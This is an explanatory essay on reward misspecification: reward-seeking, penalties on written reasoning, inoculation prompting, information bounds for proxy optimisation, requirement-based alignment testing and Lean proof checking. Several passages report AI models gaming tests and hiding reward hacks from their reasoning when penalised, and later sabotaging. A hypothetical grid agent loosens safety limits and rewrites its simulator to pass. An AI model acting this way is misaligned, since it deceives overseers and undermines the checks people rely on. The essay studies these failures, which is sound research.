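With one type of task, the trick and the general habit both grow by a factor of 22,000, so the trick remains the larger of the two. With ten types, each trick is useful for only 100 steps and grows by a factor of 2.7, while the general habit still grows by a factor of 22,000.

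The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. When its initial rarity and the variety in training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

But doing what the developer intends is also a general strategy. It earns full reward wherever the grader is right, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking. Suppose that following the developer's intentions starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that the grader is wrong in a tenth of the training steps. If reward-seeking gains by a factor of e^0.01 in each of those steps and in no others, it needs about 690 of them to catch up, or 6,900 steps in total. If the grader were always right, it would never catch up. The effect of variety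 therefore depends on how often the graders are wrong and how common each strategy is at the start.

The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more situations where the proxy and the true goal differ. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward in the new situations too. If the grader scores them correctly, a reward-seeking model and a model that has learned the true goal both get a high reward.

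Calculations of this kind have had some success with simpler traits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports predictions of which of a language model's habits would spread during reinforcement learning. The predictions were more accurate when they combined how common a habit was beforehand with how much reward it gained. The model's developers then used them to suppress habits such as needless formatting and heavy use of templates.

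In the same report, average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards across attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same reward, training cannot favour one over another. For the same reason, training cannot remove reward-seeking from a model while reward-seeking and well-intentioned attempts score equally.

### A penalty that taught a model to say less

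A designer can make the problem worse by misjudging what a penalty measures. For example, a designer who penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning may assume that if it discusses shortcuts less, it also takes fewer of them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

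Suppose the run started with 100 hacks and the number grew in line with those signs, to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A designer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, but it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. If attempts that discuss a shortcut score lower than attempts that take it silently, training makes the silent ones more common regardless of intent.

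The penalty also made the model's written reasoning less useful for finding hacks, which are much easier to find when the model discusses them openly. Even without such a penalty, written reasoning can be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one.

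### Telling the model that the measure is flawed

A developer who knows that a test is flawed but cannot fix it can at least tell the model. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. This changes the stated goal to match the proxy V, which stays the same, so a model that games the test during training is following its instructions.

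Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues trained models on solutions that gamed their tests, using prompts that asked for such solutions. Under ordinary prompts, these models gamed tests less than models trained on the same solutions without the request, and they learned the useful skills about as well. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better when used in training.

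Tan and colleagues showed how selective the effect can be. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model still answered in capitals, but in English.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested the method in reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. A model that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by attempting sabotage. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the instructions presented the cheating.

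Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how much the model has left to learn. Suppose a model would game a test 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. As with reward models, the training loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so an example of gaming has a loss of about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the loss is already low with the instruction, training should do little to change the model's general behaviour. This explanation also fits the finding that stronger prompts work better.

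MacDiarmid and colleagues emphasise the model's associations with cheating. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat against instructions often do other bad things, so a model that learns to cheat may learn those behaviours as well. Permission to cheat weakens this association. This explanation fits their own result better, because the model learned to cheat almost every time but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

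A model may also learn to behave badly only in certain contexts. If it has seen cheating only alongside a particular instruction, it may connect the two and cheat again when a later prompt resembles that instruction. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy. They cite *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), in which Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. A developer therefore has to test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble the training instruction as well as with ordinary ones.

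## How much must be said about a goal to make pursuing it safe

A developer who fixes a test, rewords an instruction or adds a penalty gives the model a little more information about the true objective U. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove, under strong assumptions, that a designer may need to give an enormous amount of this information in advance for a very capable agent to maximise a fixed proxy V safely.

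The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer writes a reward function V that scores every possible outcome. The agent then learns exactly what each policy leads to and follows the one with the highest expected score. The designer judges the result by a second reward function, U, which lies between −1 and 1. The paper calls both rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it.

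For example, an electricity company might have a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and reward it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then rewrites the simulator so the code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them, but there are far more possible tricks than anyone can list.

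### Acting at random and optimising at random

The paper compares the agent with two baselines. The contemporary value, c, is the best average true reward that a policy can get when it is chosen without any information about U or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value, m, is the best average true reward of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to U. A superintelligent robot of this kind would use all its ability to rearrange the world in some arbitrary way.

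Acting at random can be much safer than maximising a random reward. Suppose 901 of 1,000 policies leave the grid as it is, and the other 99 each cause a different disaster. A policy picked at random is harmless 90.1% of the time. But if an agent maximises a reward assigned at random to outcomes, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to score highest, however many policies lead to it, so the agent is harmless only 1% of the time.

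Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold s, which can be anywhere from just above m up to c. A "catastrophe" can therefore be quite mild. If s equals c, it only means doing worse than the best policy chosen in ignorance.

### The information bound

The mutual information I(U; V) measures, in bits, how much knowing V reveals about U. If a designer sends the agent a message of fixed length and the agent builds V from it, the message must contain at least I(U; V) bits. By Theorem 1, an agent that maximises V can reach an average true reward of s only if

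I(U; V) ≥ (1/a) × D(s, m + σ/2)

where

D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. σ is the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent gets by maximising an unrelated reward. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. Each outcome's attainability is averaged over the possible environments, and a is the largest of these averages.

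The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that U carries no information about what is attainable in the environment.

The paper first proves the result for a special case in which every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and, independently, one in a million is attainable. Each policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to safe ones, so m is 0.01 and c is 0.9. The designer asks for an average of only 0.5.

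The proof assigns each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000 and then draws one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, and the agent picks the one with the highest V. The designer must write V without knowing which label will be drawn, so for a large share of the labels, the outcome with the highest V among those with that label must be safe.

Consider a single label. If V contains no information about U, the top outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

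D(0.5, 0.01) = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.505) = 2.33 bits

Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so information about one label doesn't help with another, and the bits needed for each label add up. For a million labels, V needs about 2.3 million bits to make the top outcome 50% likely to be safe on average. The designer can't reduce this total by concentrating on some of the labels. Making the top outcome 99% likely to be safe for half of them and leaving the rest at 1% also averages 50%, but takes at least 3.2 million bits. To match the 90% that a random policy achieves, V would need at least 5.5 million bits.

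The general formula includes a σ/2 term to allow for outcomes with negative rewards. The special case doesn't need this term, and including it would lower the bound for the same numbers to about 1.1 million bits.

### Is that a lot?

The 2.3 million bits would take up about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Collecting them is much harder if they come from people comparing pairs of answers, because each choice carries at most one bit. The designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used to train their reward models.

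Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent. Each outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. Any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of safe histories.

But the theorem's first factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, picking out a safe one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many terabytes each outcome fills. The terabyte figure is right only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes terabytes of information.

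### One rule for many outcomes

This result depends largely on the assumption that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about a blackout that starts a second later, and it begins with no idea which outcomes people are likely to value. Real preferences are much more regular, and a short rule such as "no blackouts" determines the value of countless outcomes.

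Theorem 2 allows a limited form of generalisation. It divides the outcomes into known groups, with the same true reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards between groups. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now refers to the chance of reaching a group through any of its outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes is unlikely to lower the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all out of reach, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound doesn't change. If each outcome's attainability is instead independent of the others, the bound can fall sharply. For example, if each group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach a given group about 63% of the time, and the bound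 falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

Real groups presumably lie between these extremes. "The grid supplies power and nobody gets hurt" covers an immense number of detailed histories, and an operator can nearly always bring about one of them. So attainability probably doesn't stay at one in a million once the designer can describe outcomes in broad terms.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a different lower bound on how many bits several agents must exchange to agree approximately about a set of tasks. The bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks and the square of the number of agents, so it becomes huge if there are exponentially many distinct tasks. This bound, too, is most worrying where learning about one task helps little with the next.

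### Using the environment as evidence

The agent in Theorem 1 learns everything about its environment but never uses what it learns to reconsider what the designer wants. This is a serious omission, because the places where people live and work contain a lot of evidence about their goals. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged these places to suit themselves. For example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room can infer that somebody has been walking around it.

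The designer could apply the proxy-to-true mapping and have the agent maximise E[U given V] instead of V. The paper's appendix shows that this never lowers the average true reward, but the information bound still applies because the transformed proxy contains no more information about U than V did. It also still leaves out information from the environment.

Suppose instead that the agent maximises the expected true reward given both V and the environment. The following argument is an inference from the paper's definitions and not one of its theorems. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π in the actual environment, π* for the policy the agent chooses, and π₀ for the best policy chosen without information. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected J given what it knows, so

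E[J(π*) given V and the environment] ≥ E[J(π₀) given V and the environment]

This holds for every V and every environment. Averaging both sides over all of them gives the agent an average true value of at least c, the average value of π₀. So on average the agent does at least as well as the best uninformed policy, even if V contains no information.

The special case shows where the extra information comes from. In this case, the first safe policy leads to the first safe outcome on the list of attainable outcomes, the second safe policy to the second safe outcome, and so on. Unsafe policies lead to unsafe outcomes in the same order. Since 99% of outcomes are unsafe, the first unsafe policy nearly always leads to the outcome at the top of the list. So if the first policy leads to the sixtieth outcome, it is almost certainly safe. An agent could infer this from the environment, but an agent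 that maximises V alone never uses this information.

The problem is still not easy, because the agent needs a correct joint prior, meaning the right probabilities for every combination of U, V and environment. This is a stronger requirement than realizability, which only requires the prior to give the truth some weight. But the argument does show that the catastrophe in Theorem 1 comes from treating V as final, not simply from sending too few bits.

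### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues offer two remedies of their own. The first is to limit the agent's capability. This agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, then maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from that starting point, as in language model training. The optimisation pressure, t, is 1 divided by the weight on the penalty.

Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, assumes that the best uninformed policies at least sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out. If they do, then for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive pressure that together give an average true value above c.

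The proof builds such a proxy by multiplying the true value U by a small factor η and adding random noise, so that V = ηU + noise. A small enough η keeps the information below any given limit. At zero pressure the agent gets exactly c. As pressure begins to increase, the true value rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure always raises the true value above c.

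The grid with 1,000 policies shows the whole curve. Suppose the proxy scores the present grid 1 and 98 of the disasters 0, but mistakenly scores the last disaster 2. Weighting each policy by e^(tV), as before, gives:

| Pressure t | Chance of a harmless outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 95.9% |
| 2.3 | 97.8% |
| 4.6 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 3.9% |

Mild pressure steers the agent away from the 98 disasters that the proxy scores as bad, but strong pressure steers it into the one that the proxy scores too highly. Beyond a pressure of about 4.6, the company would do better with a random policy.

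The theorem guarantees that a good pressure exists for some proxy, but it doesn't give the designer a way to find it, and the gain may be tiny. Early stopping has the same problem. Testing weaker agents first may not help either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as they became more capable.

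### Learning the goal while acting

The second remedy is to keep updating V while the agent works. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future work.

In this special case, the designer needs millions of bits only because V has to cover a million possible sets of attainable outcomes. If the agent first worked out which outcomes were attainable and showed the designer the list, the designer could reply with the position of the first safe one, which takes about eight bits on average. The designer would still have to recognise a safe outcome when shown one, which may be hard if each outcome is a long technical history.

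Feedback matters even more when the goal changes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a person's preferences can switch, an agent that never uses feedback after acting makes mistakes in proportion to the time it runs. An agent that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes mistakes only in proportion to the number of switches. With two possible actions and one switch at a random point in 1,000 rounds, the first agent makes about 250 mistakes on average even if it plays as well as it can, while the second makes one.

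To avoid even one mistake that can't be undone, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask a mentor before acting in an unfamiliar state, and act alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so a risk of 0.1% per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The total risk the agent adds to the mentor's own therefore has to shrink towards zero over a long run. If only the average risk per step shrinks, the risks can still add up to a disaster.

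Both approaches also need a teacher who knows what they want, or at least how to get it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well, so their early choices are poor evidence of their goals. They prove that an observer is guaranteed to be able to learn the person's preferences in some versions of this problem, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

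### Many requirements instead of one proxy

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace a single V meant to capture the whole intention with a large collection of specific requirements. They ask whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on also meets new ones. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after the "probably approximately correct" framework for studying learning from examples.

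Each requirement has a loss function, a distribution of examples to test on, and a threshold for the highest acceptable average loss. A further distribution, T, says how likely each requirement is to come up. The objective is to minimise

the probability, for a requirement drawn from T, that the model's average loss exceeds the threshold

The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose a hazard appears in one situation out of 10,000, and human drivers always steer around it, but the model assigns only a 50% probability to doing so. The imitation loss for that situation is log 2, or 0.69, which adds just 0.00007 to the average. If the model also predicts lane position on wide roads slightly better, lowering the average loss by 0.001, it scores better overall despite being worse at avoiding collisions. With separate requirements, it would fail the one on hazards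 however well it did on wide roads.

The framework's first theorem concerns checking a finished model. It scores each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the model meets it. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average score over T minus the average score over the training requirements. To estimate this gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a tester draws N fresh requirements from T, and N more at random from the training set, and tries k new examples of each, where

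N = 8 log(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester needs 10 examples for each of 3,506 fresh requirements and for each of another 3,506 drawn from the training requirements, which makes 70,120 examples in all.

Drawing only 3,506 requirements can shift each of the two averages by up to 0.025. Judging each requirement on ten examples can add up to another 0.025, since chance can make a model seem to miss a requirement that it meets exactly. Each average can therefore be wrong by up to 0.05, and their difference by up to 0.1. Drawing more requirements would not reduce the error from judging on ten examples, which depends only on k.

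These numbers don't depend on how complicated the model is. Checking a fixed model against sampled requirements is much easier than writing down a V that is safe to maximise in every environment. But an error of 0.1 is quite loose for a squared score, since a model that met every training requirement and exceeded every new threshold by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09. Cutting the error to 0.01 raises the total to about 70 million examples, although the paper also gives a method that needs fewer, with a total that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

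Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a simpler test, which accepts a model only if it passes every check. Suppose a tester draws 600 fresh requirements and tries 35 examples of each. A model that misses more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. A good model can fail by chance, and the guarantee no longer holds if developers use the results to choose between models.

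They also describe how to train a model to meet all its training requirements by repeatedly retraining it with more weight on the ones it violates, then picking at random among the resulting models. This works if a single model could meet every requirement with room to spare and if training reliably gets close to it. But with 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1 left after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

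This doesn't establish that the requirements represent what anyone intended, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge. They also leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it will do well on new ones. A model can pass every requirement drawn from T and still violate privacy if nobody thought to include it, and adding thousands of near-duplicates of existing requirements doesn't fix that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system propose requirements and look for missing ones, but it may overlook the same things as the model being tested.

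Random draws will also usually miss rare requirements, just as random checks miss rare measurement errors. The designer can give dangerous situations more weight in T, as in the driving example, but only if they know which situations are dangerous.

### Goals that a proof checker can capture

In mathematics, the designer can sometimes state the whole goal in a few lines. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides whether the agent has succeeded, then V and U are the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give this as an exceptional case in which the gap between proxy and goal can disappear. This is the opposite extreme from independent rewards, because a short program correctly judges every possible proof. However hard the agent searches, it won't find an invalid proof that the checker accepts.

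Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the remaining difficulty is stating the theorem correctly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can easily write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis, and prove it without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also lets users redefine basic notions such as the natural numbers, so a statement can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else.

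Honest mistakes are common too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found a problem in a standard benchmark that nobody could prove, because its Lean version lacked a pair of parentheses. Another had three extra assumptions that made it easier than the original competition question. *h1* (2026) reports a geometry problem about the smallest triangle among a set of points, whose formal version allowed negative areas and triangles with repeated corners, so proving it doesn't establish the intended result. *h1* also warns that an agent allowed to edit a definition the theorem refers to can make the theorem trivially true.

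The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows what a careful check involves. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The community certified it within a day, after checking that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools compared the theorem proved with Mathlib's version, and several separately written checkers went through the proof.

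People could trust the result without reading 17 million lines, but they did have to read the statement, which was short enough for experts to get right. The checker measures only whether the theorem is true, and the community is still waiting for work that explains the new ideas in the proof. If the goal had been for mathematicians to understand why the hypothesis holds, the checker would have been a proxy that left out most of what they wanted.
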